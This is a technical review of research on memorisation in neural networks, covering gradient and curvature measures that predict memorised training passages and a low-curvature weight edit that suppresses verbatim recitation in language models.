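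At step 10,000 of training the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss alone gave an accuracy of 84.4%, the gradient features alone 75.0%, and both together 90.6%. The combined accuracy peaked at 96.1% at step 40,000. Adding the gradient features helped more in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where it raised accuracy at step 10,000 from 77.3% with the loss alone to 88.3%. Larger models also predict the control passages well, which makes the loss less informative.

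At step 10,000, the improvement amounts to eight more correct classifications out of 128 for the smaller model and 14 more for the larger one. Some of the smaller gain could be due to chance. Half the passages were memorised, which makes the task much easier than finding rare cases in a real training set. The classifier also learnt from labels showing which passages the finished model reproduced, and a developer partway through training would not have those labels. Labels from an earlier model might work instead, but this experiment did not test that.

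Judging by the classifier's weights, high self-alignment was the strongest sign that a passage would be memorised when the loss was left out, but it added little once the loss was included. The features that did help alongside the loss were sensitivity and alignment with other text and weight decay, which concern how easily later training could erase a passage. A method that measures only a passage's effect on itself may therefore give much of the same information as the loss.

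Computation is a serious obstacle. Averaging a passage's gradient along the path of an update takes 100 gradient calculations, whereas training takes one. Measuring every passage in the training data at a single checkpoint would need about 100 times as many gradients as training did. Eichin and colleagues call this infeasible and suggest looking for substitutes that need less computation in the gradients that training already computes. They left out the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model because it required too much computation.

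### Predictions before fine-tuning

Gradient measurements that need less compute worked well in a different setting. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, asked which passages a pretrained model would memorise during further training on new data. For each passage, they measured the length of the gradient, took one small step of gradient descent on that passage alone, recorded the fall in loss and then undid the step. For a small step, the fall is approximately TracIn's self-influence at one checkpoint. They also divided the fall by the starting loss, so that a small fall could still stand out in a passage that the model already predicted well.

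They fine-tuned the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million sequences from each of six datasets, with three separate runs per dataset. A passage counted as memorised if the model could continue its first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50. They left out passages the model could reproduce before fine-tuning. The table gives the probability, averaged over the three runs, that the classifier ranks a random memorised passage above a random non-memorised one. Guessing would score 0.5.

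| Fine-tuning data | Loss features | Gradient features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.983 |
| The Stack (code) | 0.897 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| Enron (emails) | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.985 |

Gradient features alone predicted memorisation better than loss features on five of the six datasets, the reverse of the pretraining result. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason. Borkar and colleagues had far more examples and a more flexible classifier, and a single pass of fine-tuning probably leaves a model closer to its starting point than pretraining does. Even a classifier with a high ranking score can produce many false alarms when memorised passages are rare.

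Gradients indicate how easily a model can learn a passage, but repetition also strongly affects whether the model learns it word for word. Borkar and colleagues compared memorised passages with others that had nearly the same starting loss and the same fall in loss after one step. Among the fast-learnt mathematics passages, eight-token sequences from a typical memorised continuation appeared about 4,700 times elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, compared with 35 times for the comparison passages. A gradient calculated for a single passage before training does not account for how often similar text will follow.

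### Where the gradients concentrate

The location of a passage's gradient may also help to identify memorisation. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-Neo 125M after training, comparing 50 paragraphs that it could continue exactly for 50 tokens with 50 for which it got at most the first ten tokens right. The memorised paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, as expected from their lower loss, but more of their gradient lay in the lower layers, those nearest the input. The paper is inconsistent about whether these lower-layer gradients were also larger in absolute terms. Partly memorised paragraphs fell in between. Stoehr and colleagues proposed training a detector on such patterns but did not build one.

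To check whether the location mattered, they fine-tuned the model to forget particular paragraphs while preserving its behaviour on others. Changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients for this goal worked better than changing all the weights, but changing a random 0.1% did not work.

Eichin and colleagues also found that self-alignment and sensitivity were highest in Pythia's lower layers. They ranked weights by how much the 64 memorised passages' own updates to each weight had lowered the loss on those passages, then set the highest-ranked weights to zero in the finished 1-billion-parameter model. Zeroing one in 5,000 weights left almost none of the passages extractable when the rankings came from the first 2,000 steps, and one in 50,000 was enough when they came from later in training. In the smaller ablations, the loss on control passages rose by less than 0.1, which means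 the typical probability of a correct token fell by at most about 10%.

This is causal evidence that the chosen weights matter for reciting these passages, but it does not show that the weights store them. The exact-match test is sensitive to small changes. If an ablation had a 3% chance of changing the model's top prediction at each token, about 62% of 32-token continuations would fail. The rankings can also mislead. When Eichin and colleagues included the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token, those weights dominated the ranking, but zeroing them damaged predictions on ordinary text as much as it damaged recitation.

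In the same model, zeroing a single attention head in the first layer left only six of the 64 passages extractable, but raised the loss on control passages by about 0.25. No single head tested had a similar effect in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites work that reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers instead, while preserving the model's performance.

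## Why would memorised text lie in low-curvature directions?

Merullo and colleagues suppressed recitation by removing low-curvature directions from a language model's weights. They measured curvature by how the average loss responds to changes in the weights, and a direction that matters greatly for one passage may hardly affect an average over millions. Experiments on small networks support this explanation for some layers and some kinds of memorised material, but not for others. The result doesn't conflict with studies of image models that find the sharpest curvature around memorised images, because those studies measure how the loss on one image responds to changes in that image.

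### Sharp curvature around single images

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured the curvature of an image classifier's loss with respect to the pixels of each training image. They kept the weights fixed, shifted every pixel up or down by a tiny amount $h$, and checked how much the gradient with respect to the pixels changed. If $v_i$ is a vector of random signs and $L_t$ is the loss after training pass $t$, the score of image $x$ is

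$$\text{Curv}(x)=\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert\nabla_x L_t(x+hv_i)-\nabla_x L_t(x)\big\rVert^2$$

Each image's score used ten random shifts and was averaged over all $T$ passes of training. Typical examples of a class had low scores, while rare, ambiguous and mislabelled images had high ones.

Garg and colleagues trained only one network, but their scores resembled those that Feldman and Zhang had obtained by retraining thousands. The cosine similarity was 0.82 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures are less impressive than they look, because both sets of scores are mostly non-negative. Two unrelated lists of exponentially distributed numbers would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

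A test with deliberate errors is easier to interpret. Garg and colleagues mislabelled 1% of CIFAR-10 and ranked the images by curvature. A random mislabelled image ranked above a random correctly labelled one 97.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% when images were ranked by the network's lack of confidence. With 10% of labels wrong on CIFAR-100, curvature had almost no advantage (84.3% against 83.4%).

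When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, 45 of the 100 highest-curvature ImageNet images belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels, while many duplicates with matching labels did not have unusually high curvature. Copies of the Gettysburg Address resemble the matching pairs, since the same words follow each passage in every copy. A version of this curvature score for text might therefore miss passages that a model recites.

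Curvature also depends on when it is measured. Average curvature on the training images rose until the network began to overfit, then fell. Further training on images the network already classifies correctly flattens the loss around them, just as it shrinks the gradients of well-fitted text. Garg and colleagues therefore averaged curvature over all of training.

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, tried to explain the correlation with a theorem. Under several assumptions, the memorisation score of image $i$ satisfies

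$$|\text{mem}(i)|\le\frac{1}{L_{\max}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Curv}(i)\big]+c$$

Here $L_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss, and the curvature is that of a network trained without the image. The constant $c$ is the same for every image but grows with the size of the training set. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100, one term in $c$ is about 200,000 times the gap between the training loss and the true average loss, divided by $L_{\max}$. Since a memorisation score cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only if that gap is below about five millionths of $L_{\max}$. Classifiers that memorise their training images usually have far larger gaps.

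The experimental evidence is stronger than the theorem, but it tests the theorem less directly than it appears to. Ravikumar and colleagues sorted images into 50 bins by memorisation score and found that the highest curvature in each bin rose roughly linearly with the score. The theorem implies that highly memorised images cannot have low curvature, so the lowest curvature in each bin would be a better test.

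### Sharp peaks in image generators

Diffusion models are a closer parallel to language models, because they can reproduce training data and not just label it. A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. In effect, it learns a probability density over possible images, and a memorised image can form a narrow peak in that density.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes*, Jeon, Kim and No (2025) produced such a peak by training a model on handwritten digits with one image of a "9" repeated many times. They computed the Hessian of the log-density with respect to the image. It had large negative eigenvalues around the memorised "9", which means that the density falls steeply as the image changes, but not around images of a "3", which the model had not memorised. They found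 similar differences in the image generator Stable Diffusion, even at the first step of generation.

Sharpness can also have causes other than memorisation. A black background is the visual equivalent of the counting sequence. If a prompt asks for one, the background pixels can barely vary, so the density is sharply peaked in those directions whether or not the model is copying. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, therefore subtract the curvature of a less closely fitted model, such as an earlier version of the same one. The difference shows which regions of an image the model copied.

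A single number for overall sharpness can also fail to detect memorisation when curvature differs by direction. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, found that such measures separated memorised prompts from others well when the model's input was mostly noise, but less well near the end of generation, when the density was much steeper in some directions than in others. They improved detection by adding a measure of direction.

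The result most relevant to flagging individual passages comes from image models. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on between 128 and 10,240 images and tracked the curvature of the loss with respect to the image. Average curvature on the training images rose with the share of generated images that were copies, so it could indicate that a model was memorising. In the models trained on faces, curvature on held-out images began to diverge from curvature on training images as copying accelerated. But once copying was widespread, an image's own curvature did not predict how often the model copied it.

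### From pixels to tokens

None of these image measures carries over directly to text, because a token, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed by a small amount, so the loss has no derivative with respect to it. Researchers can instead corrupt the text and observe the effect, or add noise to the model's internal activations.

*Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of code models, proposes that even slight damage to a prompt abruptly disrupts memorised completions, whereas performance on other text declines gradually. It illustrates this with one Shakespeare poem and one recent BBC text, which are too little evidence for a general rule and differ in much more than whether the model had memorised them.

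Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, ran a broader test on six families of language models, with up to 32 billion parameters. They added random noise to the output of the first layer and compared the later layers with those of a run without noise. The later layers partly corrected the noise, but less for memorised sequences than for unmemorised ones. Code and other highly structured text made up about 75% of the memorised sequences in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, so the type of text may account for some of the difference.

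These results concern sensitivity to the input. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the image studies measure this and not sensitivity to the weights, but consider the distinction unimportant for their argument. For a single example, there is indeed a connection. Suppose a network's first layer computes $s=Wx$, and let $H_s$ be the curvature of the loss with respect to $s$. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes $s$ by $W\delta$, and changing the weights by $\Delta$ changes it by $\Delta x$. The corresponding curvatures are

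$$(W\delta)^{\top}H_s\,(W\delta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(\Delta x)^{\top}H_s\,(\Delta x)$$

Both contain $H_s$, so an example with high curvature in its input will often also have high curvature in the first layer's weights. The connection is loose, because the input curvature also depends on the weights and the weight curvature also depends on the input. Explaining why memorised material could nevertheless lie in low-curvature directions requires looking at the average over many examples.

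### Why averaging makes private directions look flat

The Fisher matrix, which stands in for the curvature of the average loss, is the mean of one matrix $F_i$ per training passage. Its curvature along a direction $v$ of length 1 is therefore also a mean:

$$v^{\top}Fv=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v^{\top}F_i\,v,\qquad v^{\top}F_i\,v=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y}\Big[\big(v^{\top}\nabla_\theta\log p(\hat y\mid x_i)\big)^2\Big]\ge 0$$

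Many passages use a direction that serves grammar, so it keeps its curvature when we average over all $N$ training passages. If only one passage uses a direction, dividing by $N$ reduces its curvature to almost zero. The table shows invented examples for a million training passages.

| Direction of weight change | Curvature in each passage that uses it | Passages that use it | Average curvature |
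|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all passages | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Private to one passage | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Private to a passage with 100 copies | 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Weakly used by all passages | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |

The direction private to one passage has a hundred times the curvature of the shared direction when measured on that passage, but 10,000 times less on average. A direction can therefore be sharp for a memorised passage and still have low average curvature. The argument also holds if saturation has flattened the passage's own loss, since a private direction with a curvature of 1 on that passage would average only 0.000001.

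Averaging dilutes the sharp directions of individual examples. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions "largely cancel", which is less accurate because the terms are averages of squares and can't be negative. If one passage has a gradient of +1 along a direction and another has −1, the gradients cancel to an average of 0, but the average of their squares is 1.

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, explains why networks generalise by the averaging of gradients. Similar examples have similar gradients, which reinforce one another, so training favours changes that help many examples at once. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) extends the idea to memorisation, which it describes as fitting examples one by one when they share no pattern. This account is about what a network learns, whereas the Fisher average measures how sensitive the trained network is to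 changes in its weights.

The row for 100 copies is inferred from the formula, not measured in an experiment. Average curvature along a private direction rises in proportion to the number of copies, which is also why repeated text has lower self-influence. With 10,000 copies, it would match the curvature of the shared direction. A much-quoted text such as the Gettysburg Address might therefore lie in higher-curvature directions than the forum post, which appears only once. The increase could be smaller in practice, because repetition usually makes a model's predictions more confident, which lowers their curvature.

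The table's last row shows a problem for detection. A direction that every passage uses weakly has the same average curvature as one that matters only to a single memorised passage, so the eigenvalue alone cannot distinguish them. Rare words may make detection harder still. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in a linear model, classes of very unequal frequency produce imbalanced gradients and Hessians. In a language model the classes are tokens, so some low-curvature directions may reflect unusual vocabulary instead of memorised passages.

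A passage's share of the average depends on more than its frequency. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) points out that once a network classifies most examples correctly, a few difficult ones strongly influence the overall gradient. The Fisher matrix may have a similar bias, because passages contribute more to it when the model's predictions are uncertain.

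### Random images in a small network

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the averaging argument on networks where they knew which examples were memorised. They added 500 randomly labelled images of random noise to the CIFAR-10 training set and trained a ResNet-20 image classifier until it got every training example right. Since the noise had no relation to the labels, the network could get those images right only by memorising them.

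They then computed the exact Fisher matrix for one layer at a time, rather than the K-FAC approximation that Merullo and colleagues used. They kept the part of the layer's weights along the $k$ eigenvectors with the highest curvature and set the rest to zero. If memorised material lies in low-curvature directions, a moderate $k$ should preserve accuracy on photographs and reduce it on the noise images.

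In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough to separate photographs from noise images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs was close to its maximum, for both training and test images, while the network recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise images rose together as the number of directions, $k$, increased, and no choice of $k$ separated them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the network's representations of photographs and noise have merged by the last layer.

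The first-layer result supports the link between memorisation and low curvature, but it is weaker evidence for private directions. The first layer of a standard ResNet-20 has only 432 weights, so it cannot hold 500 perpendicular directions, one for each noise image. The noise images may instead share directions that photographs rarely use, since photographs have smoother textures.

Another experiment also suggests that noise images share some of their high-curvature directions. Bernstein and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix for a single noise image and removed its highest-curvature directions from the network. Removing nine directions reduced accuracy on the set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, but reduced accuracy on test photographs only from 84.3% to 83.4%. If each noise image had its own directions, removing those of one image should have barely affected the others.

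They also measured how many examples contribute to each eigenvector. If $c_i$ is the curvature that example $i$ contributes along an eigenvector, the participation ratio is

$$\Psi=\frac{\big(\sum_i c_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i c_i^2}$$

It equals 1 if all $n$ examples contribute equally and $1/n$ if only one contributes. The eigenvalue lacks this information, which would separate the weakly shared direction in the table from the private one. In the first layer, photographs dominated the high-curvature directions and noise images dominated the low-curvature ones. The ratio fell about tenfold from the top of the spectrum to the bottom, whereas it would have fallen about 50,000-fold between a direction shared by every example and one used by a single example.

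### Wrong labels

In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and again trained the network to 100% accuracy. The images were ordinary, and the network had to memorise only the labels. This is closer to memorising text than the experiment with random noise, because a memorised forum post looks much like other English text, while noise looks nothing like a photograph.

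The participation ratios no longer separated mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones. Both groups contributed in the same proportion across the whole first-layer spectrum. Keeping only the high-curvature directions of that layer still affected the groups differently, but did not remove all the memorised labels. The network did assign some mislabelled images their true labels, at a rate well above chance.

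The results also depended on which images went into the Fisher matrix. In the third-to-last layer, a matrix computed from correctly labelled images alone gave a clear separation, with accuracy on photographs peaking before the wrong labels had fully returned. When the matrix included mislabelled images, the separation was much weaker. For all layers together, it broke down.

This is a problem for anyone using curvature to find memorised examples, because choosing clean data for the matrix requires already knowing which examples are clean. The problem may be less severe in a language model, because a passage that occurs once is a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus, whereas mislabelled images made up a tenth of the data here. But memorised passages could still have a noticeable effect collectively, and the experiment did not vary the share of wrong labels, so it does not show when the separation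 returns.

Examining examples one at a time gave a clearer signal. After Bernstein and colleagues removed an image's own highest-curvature directions, the network was more likely to misclassify the image if it had been mislabelled during training. More of the mislabelled images returned to their true class than kept the wrong label. Removing nine directions for one mislabelled image left accuracy on the mislabelled set at 99.8%, so these directions appear more specific to a single image than those of the noise images. The same test could be tried on text, but it would require a separate Fisher calculation and model edit for every passage.

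### Memorised tasks in a small Transformer

The only Transformer in the study worked with numbers, not language. Each input was a list of pairs $(x,y)$ with $y=w^{\top}x$, where the hidden vector $w$ was the same for every pair in the list. To predict the last $y$, the model had to infer $w$ from the earlier pairs. It trained on a limited set of hidden vectors. At first it learnt to infer new ones, but with further training it memorised the set and became worse at inferring vectors it had not seen.

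Bernstein and colleagues applied their edit to each component of this three-block model. Keeping only the high-curvature directions in the second block's multilayer perceptron made the model worse on the memorised rules and better on new ones, recovering about half of the performance on new rules that it had lost since its best point in training. The same edit to any other component made the model worse on both.

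This shows that low-curvature directions in a Transformer can hold memorised content that interferes with a more general skill. However, the model had memorised rules, each of which applied to many inputs, rather than particular sequences. Each rule would have contributed to the Fisher matrix through all the lists that used it, so dilution over single examples does not fully explain the low curvature. Bernstein and colleagues also warn that the pattern across layers may be qualitatively different in larger models.

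### A linear model of memorised errors

Bernstein and colleagues studied when removing low-curvature directions should help by analysing a linear model, where the answer can be calculated exactly. Each example has $r$ informative features, which determine its correct label, and $d$ "barcode" features, which are random numbers with a variance of 1. The barcode features identify the example but carry no information about its label. Some training labels have the wrong sign.

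The model learns to predict labels by least squares from $n$ examples. In a finite sample, the barcodes happen to correlate slightly with the label errors, so the fitted model uses them to reproduce some of those errors. On new examples, the same weights just add noise. Deleting the barcode weights after training therefore reduces the average squared error on correctly labelled new data by

$$\Delta R=\text{Tr}(\Sigma_\xi)\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1}\qquad\text{if } n-r>d+1$$

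$\text{Tr}(\Sigma_\xi)$ is the total variance of the label noise. For a single label of size 1 that has the wrong sign with probability $\rho$, it equals $4\rho(1-\rho)$. With 10% of labels wrong, one informative feature, 200 barcode features and 1,002 examples, the reduction is $0.36\times200/800=0.09$. With 10,002 examples it falls to about 0.007, because chance correlations weaken with more data.

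This formula assumes that someone knows which weights belong to the barcodes. Curvature provides only an approximate guide. In a linear model with squared error, the curvature along a feature is proportional to its average square, so informative features stand out only if they vary more than the barcodes do. The barcodes have a true variance of 1, but in a finite sample some combination of them will appear to vary more. An informative feature with variance $\mu^2$ has a distinct place in the spectrum only if

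$$\mu^2>1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

With 200 barcode features and 1,002 examples, the threshold is about 1.45. A useful feature with a variance of 1.2 would merge with the barcodes, even though it varies more than any one of them. Removing the low-curvature directions would then remove part of the useful feature along with the memorised errors. With 10,002 examples the threshold falls to about 1.14, so the feature becomes distinguishable.

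Because of this mixing, the best number of directions to keep depends on how many labels are wrong. The model performs best with all its directions when few labels are wrong, and with an intermediate number when more are wrong. By analogy, rare but useful knowledge in a language model could occupy the same low-curvature directions as memorised text.

In the barcode model, memorised material has low curvature for a different reason. Every example has a value for every barcode feature, so no direction is private. Because these values follow a normal distribution, the participation ratio along each barcode direction is about 1/3, far above the $1/n$ of a private direction. Curvature is low in these directions because the features vary little, as in the table's row for directions that all passages use weakly. A model can therefore spread the errors it has memorised across many shared directions,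 and no single direction would then identify a memorised passage.

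## What do low-curvature directions hold in real language models?

Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature directions from three layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model, which stopped nearly all the recitation they tested. This left logical reasoning almost unchanged but made the model much worse at arithmetic and at recalling rare facts, so these directions support more than memorised passages. Other edits that ignore curvature also suppress recitation, so it is unclear how much memorised text depends on these directions in particular.

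### Which text activates them

Before editing OLMo 2 7B, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorised text uses low-curvature directions more than clean text does. They computed K-FAC statistics from about 20 million tokens of the model's training corpus and used them to find the eigenvectors of each layer's activation matrix $A$. They then measured how strongly activations from memorised and clean text pointed along the eigenvectors in each eigenvalue band. At layer 22, activations along the half of the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues were 23.1% stronger for memorised text, while those along the tenth with the highest eigenvalues were 26% stronger for clean text.

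K-FAC estimates the curvature of a weight direction by multiplying an input eigenvalue by an output eigenvalue, but this test uses only the input eigenvalue. An input eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0.1 may count as low in the test, yet pairing it with an output eigenvector whose eigenvalue is 100 gives a curvature of 10. The activation ratios therefore show which inputs memorised text produces, but are only indirect evidence of which weight directions it uses.

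The definition of the eigenvectors also makes this result less surprising. An eigenvalue of $A$ is the average squared activation along its eigenvector, so ordinary text activates the top eigenvectors most. Text that is unusual for any reason tends to activate them less and the others more. The memorised passages that Merullo and colleagues print include lists of HTML tags, advertising boilerplate and Bible verses, which differ from ordinary prose in other ways besides being memorised. Comparing them with clean text of the same genres would show how much of the difference in activation comes from memorisation.

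Averaging over tokens could, however, understate the effect. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compared the probability a language model gives each token with that from a reference model that had seen the passages less often. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the 10% of positions with the largest advantage over the reference accounted for 30% to 89% of the total advantage. They did not measure curvature, but if activations follow a similar pattern, an average increase of 23.1% could come from one token in ten responding 3.3 times as strongly as normal while the other nine respond normally.

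Training choices also affect the pattern. Merullo and colleagues trained vision transformers (image classifiers with a similar architecture to language models) on data with 10% of the labels wrong. With stronger weight decay, mislabelled and correctly labelled images tended to differ more sharply across curvature bands. A test calibrated on one model may therefore not suit another that was trained differently.

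### How the edit works

The edit removes part of a weight matrix $W$ without any further training. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the AI interpretability company behind the research, describes the procedure in outline. In the notation used for K-FAC earlier, it runs as follows:

1. Run the model on unlabelled text and collect the activation matrix $A$ and the output-gradient matrix $S$.
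2. Find the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $S$ and $v_j$ of $A$, and multiply their eigenvalues to get the curvature $\sigma_i\alpha_j$ of each pair.
3. Calculate how much of the weight matrix lies along each pair, $C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j$.
4. Starting with the highest curvature, keep pairs until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, such as 60%. Set the coefficients of all the others to zero.
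5. Rebuild the matrix from the pairs that remain:

$$W'=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{kept}}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top}$$

Suppose a small layer has two output eigenvectors with eigenvalues of 4 and 2, and three input eigenvectors with eigenvalues of 5, 3 and 2. Multiplying each output eigenvalue by each input eigenvalue gives six products that add up to 60. The edit must keep pairs whose products total at least 36, which is 60% of that sum. The coefficients in the table are invented.

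| Pair | Curvature $\sigma_i\alpha_j$ | Running share of total | Coefficient $C_{ij}$ | Kept at 60%? | $\sigma_i\alpha_jC_{ij}^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1,v_1$ | 20 | 33% | 2 | Yes | 80 |
| $u_1,v_2$ | 12 | 53% | 1 | Yes | 12 |
| $u_2,v_1$ | 10 | 70% | 1 | Yes | 10 |
| $u_1,v_3$ | 8 | 83% | 3 | No | 72 |
| $u_2,v_2$ | 6 | 93% | 4 | No | 96 |
| $u_2,v_3$ | 4 | 100% | 1 | No | 4 |

The first two pairs account for only 53% of the curvature, so the edit also keeps the third. It keeps the part of the layer that maps the input direction $v_2$ to the output direction $u_1$ and removes the part that maps $v_2$ to $u_2$, so the layer can still respond to $v_2$, but in fewer ways.

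The edit removes pairs with low curvature regardless of their coefficients $C_{ij}$, although the coefficients determine how much each deletion changes the model. Deleting a pair moves the weights by $-C_{ij}$ along its direction, which changes the average predictions by roughly half the value in the last column. That value is largest for the pair $u_2,v_2$, but the edit still removes it because its curvature is low.

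*K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an unofficial project to reproduce the research, proposes ranking pairs by the last column instead, which would keep only $u_2,v_2$ and $u_1,v_1$ in the example. This should preserve ordinary predictions better, but it might also preserve recitation. A large coefficient in a low-curvature direction could mean that training moved the weights far to fit a few passages, and the new ranking would tend to keep those coefficients.

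### How much recitation the edit stops

Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 passages from the training corpus for which the 7-billion-parameter model, given a 64-token prefix, could correctly produce the next 48 tokens. They removed near-identical continuations, used half the passages to choose settings and tested the edit on the other half. A second test used 512 famous historical quotations whose last eight tokens the model could supply. Because they selected text the model could already recite, the recitation rate before the edit was almost 100%.

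They tried keeping between 60% and 90% of the curvature in various sets of up to three layers, editing two of the three weight matrices in each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP). The best setting kept 60%, the lowest share they tried, in layers 23 to 25 of 32.

They compared this edit with two others. BalancedSubnet is a supervised method that learns which individual weights to switch off in order to suppress a given set of memorised passages. Singular-value truncation breaks a weight matrix into components and keeps the largest, without using gradients or text. Each method had its own best settings, and truncation changed a different layer (21). In the table, an output is "near-exact" if it can be corrected with token insertions, deletions and replacements totalling at most a quarter of the continuation's length.

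| Model and edit | Exact, training passages | Exact, quotations | Near-exact, quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 19.04 |
| Low-curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 22.84 |
| Singular-value truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 23.59 |
| 1 billion parameters, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 23.19 |
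| Low-curvature edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 39.9% | 26.53 |
| Singular-value truncation | 3.2% | 39.6% | 48.5% | 26.94 |
| BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 66.0% | 25.41 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, measured here on ordinary text. The rise from 19.04 to 22.84 means the average loss increased by 0.18, so the typical probability assigned to the correct token fell by about 17%. This drop is noticeable but much smaller than the fall in recitation.

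The quotations are the more important test, because nobody used them to choose settings or train an edit. In the larger model, BalancedSubnet left 60.0% of them intact, compared with 16.1% for the low-curvature edit. BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed the kind of passage it had trained on, often by producing nonsense such as the word "measure" repeated. The low-curvature edit usually left fluent text. However, BalancedSubnet did less to disturb the ranking of likely next tokens in ordinary text, scoring 0.97 against 0.91 on a scale where 1 means no change.

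Matching eight tokens is much easier than matching 48, so the survival of 16.1% of quotations, against 3.4% of the 48-token continuations, doesn't mean that quotations were harder to suppress. If each token independently had a 93% chance of surviving the edit, about 3% of 48-token continuations would survive, compared with 56% of eight-token ones. Only 16.1% of quotations did, which suggests, on this crude assumption, that the edit disrupted them more per token.

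Goodfire describes the training passages as ones both methods had been trained on, but according to the paper's appendix, the test half was separate. The appendix is more detailed, which suggests it is right. If so, the 3.4% is a fair result on unseen passages. The quotations were separate in either case.

### What remains after the edit

The edited model can still reproduce parts of some memorised passages. When Merullo and colleagues repeated the test with prompts shifted in position, the average length of exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They consider the edit robust because the match grew by more in earlier work on other unlearning methods (from 19 to 35 tokens and from 23 to 36). In relative terms, however, their own increase was larger, since the match doubled. They also warn that memorised text may return after further training, and do not claim to have removed it entirely.

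In sample outputs, the edited model still correctly continued the opening words of the preamble to the US Constitution with "establish Justice, insure domestic Tranquility". It began the first Harry Potter book with nearly the right words but placed Privet Drive in London. It failed to complete the witches' chant from *Macbeth*.

The preamble's survival fits the prediction that a text with very many copies would lie in higher-curvature directions, which the edit keeps. But the *Macbeth* lines are also famous, and a few examples can't establish a relationship with frequency. A proper test would measure how survival changes with the number of copies in the training corpus.

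One of the training passages, a series of regularly spaced numbers, resembles the counting sequence. The edited model continued the regular part correctly before departing from the original. The test records this as suppressed recitation, although the model can still count. Some of the fall in recitation may therefore come from small errors in predictable text.

### Does curvature matter?

In the 7-billion-parameter model, singular-value truncation suppressed recitation almost as well as the low-curvature edit. The two methods differed by about seven of 512 quotations recited exactly, which could easily be due to chance, and truncation raised perplexity slightly less. Ordering components by curvature was therefore not necessary to suppress most recitation.

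The low-curvature edit had a clearer advantage over truncation in other tests. It left fewer near-exact quotations in the larger model and fewer exact ones in the smaller model. In a vision transformer trained with 10% of labels wrong, both edits reduced the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The low-curvature edit restored the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, compared with 58.9% for truncation. It also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, whereas truncation raised it only to 67.8%. So curvature seems to help separate memorised from general content, but the advantage varies by model and measure.

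The edit also relies on some supervision. The K-FAC statistics need no labels, but Merullo and colleagues chose the layers and the 60% threshold by checking how well each setting suppressed known memorised passages. This doesn't invalidate the results on held-out passages, but someone without a set of memorised passages would not know which layers to edit, and the results do not show how well an arbitrary choice would work.

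Editing a different part of the model can have a similar effect. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) trained on/off switches to turn off as many attention heads as possible without raising the loss on a set of Wikipedia articles. This training used no memorised text. They then tested recitation on passages that each model had continued exactly for 32 tokens before the edit.

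| Model and heads removed | Passages still recited | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, none | 5,540 | 10.08 |
| GPT-2 XL, 729 redundant heads | 473 | 9.16 |
| GPT-2 XL, 729 random heads | 330 | 146.82 |
| Pythia 6.9B, none | 20,000 | 6.90 |
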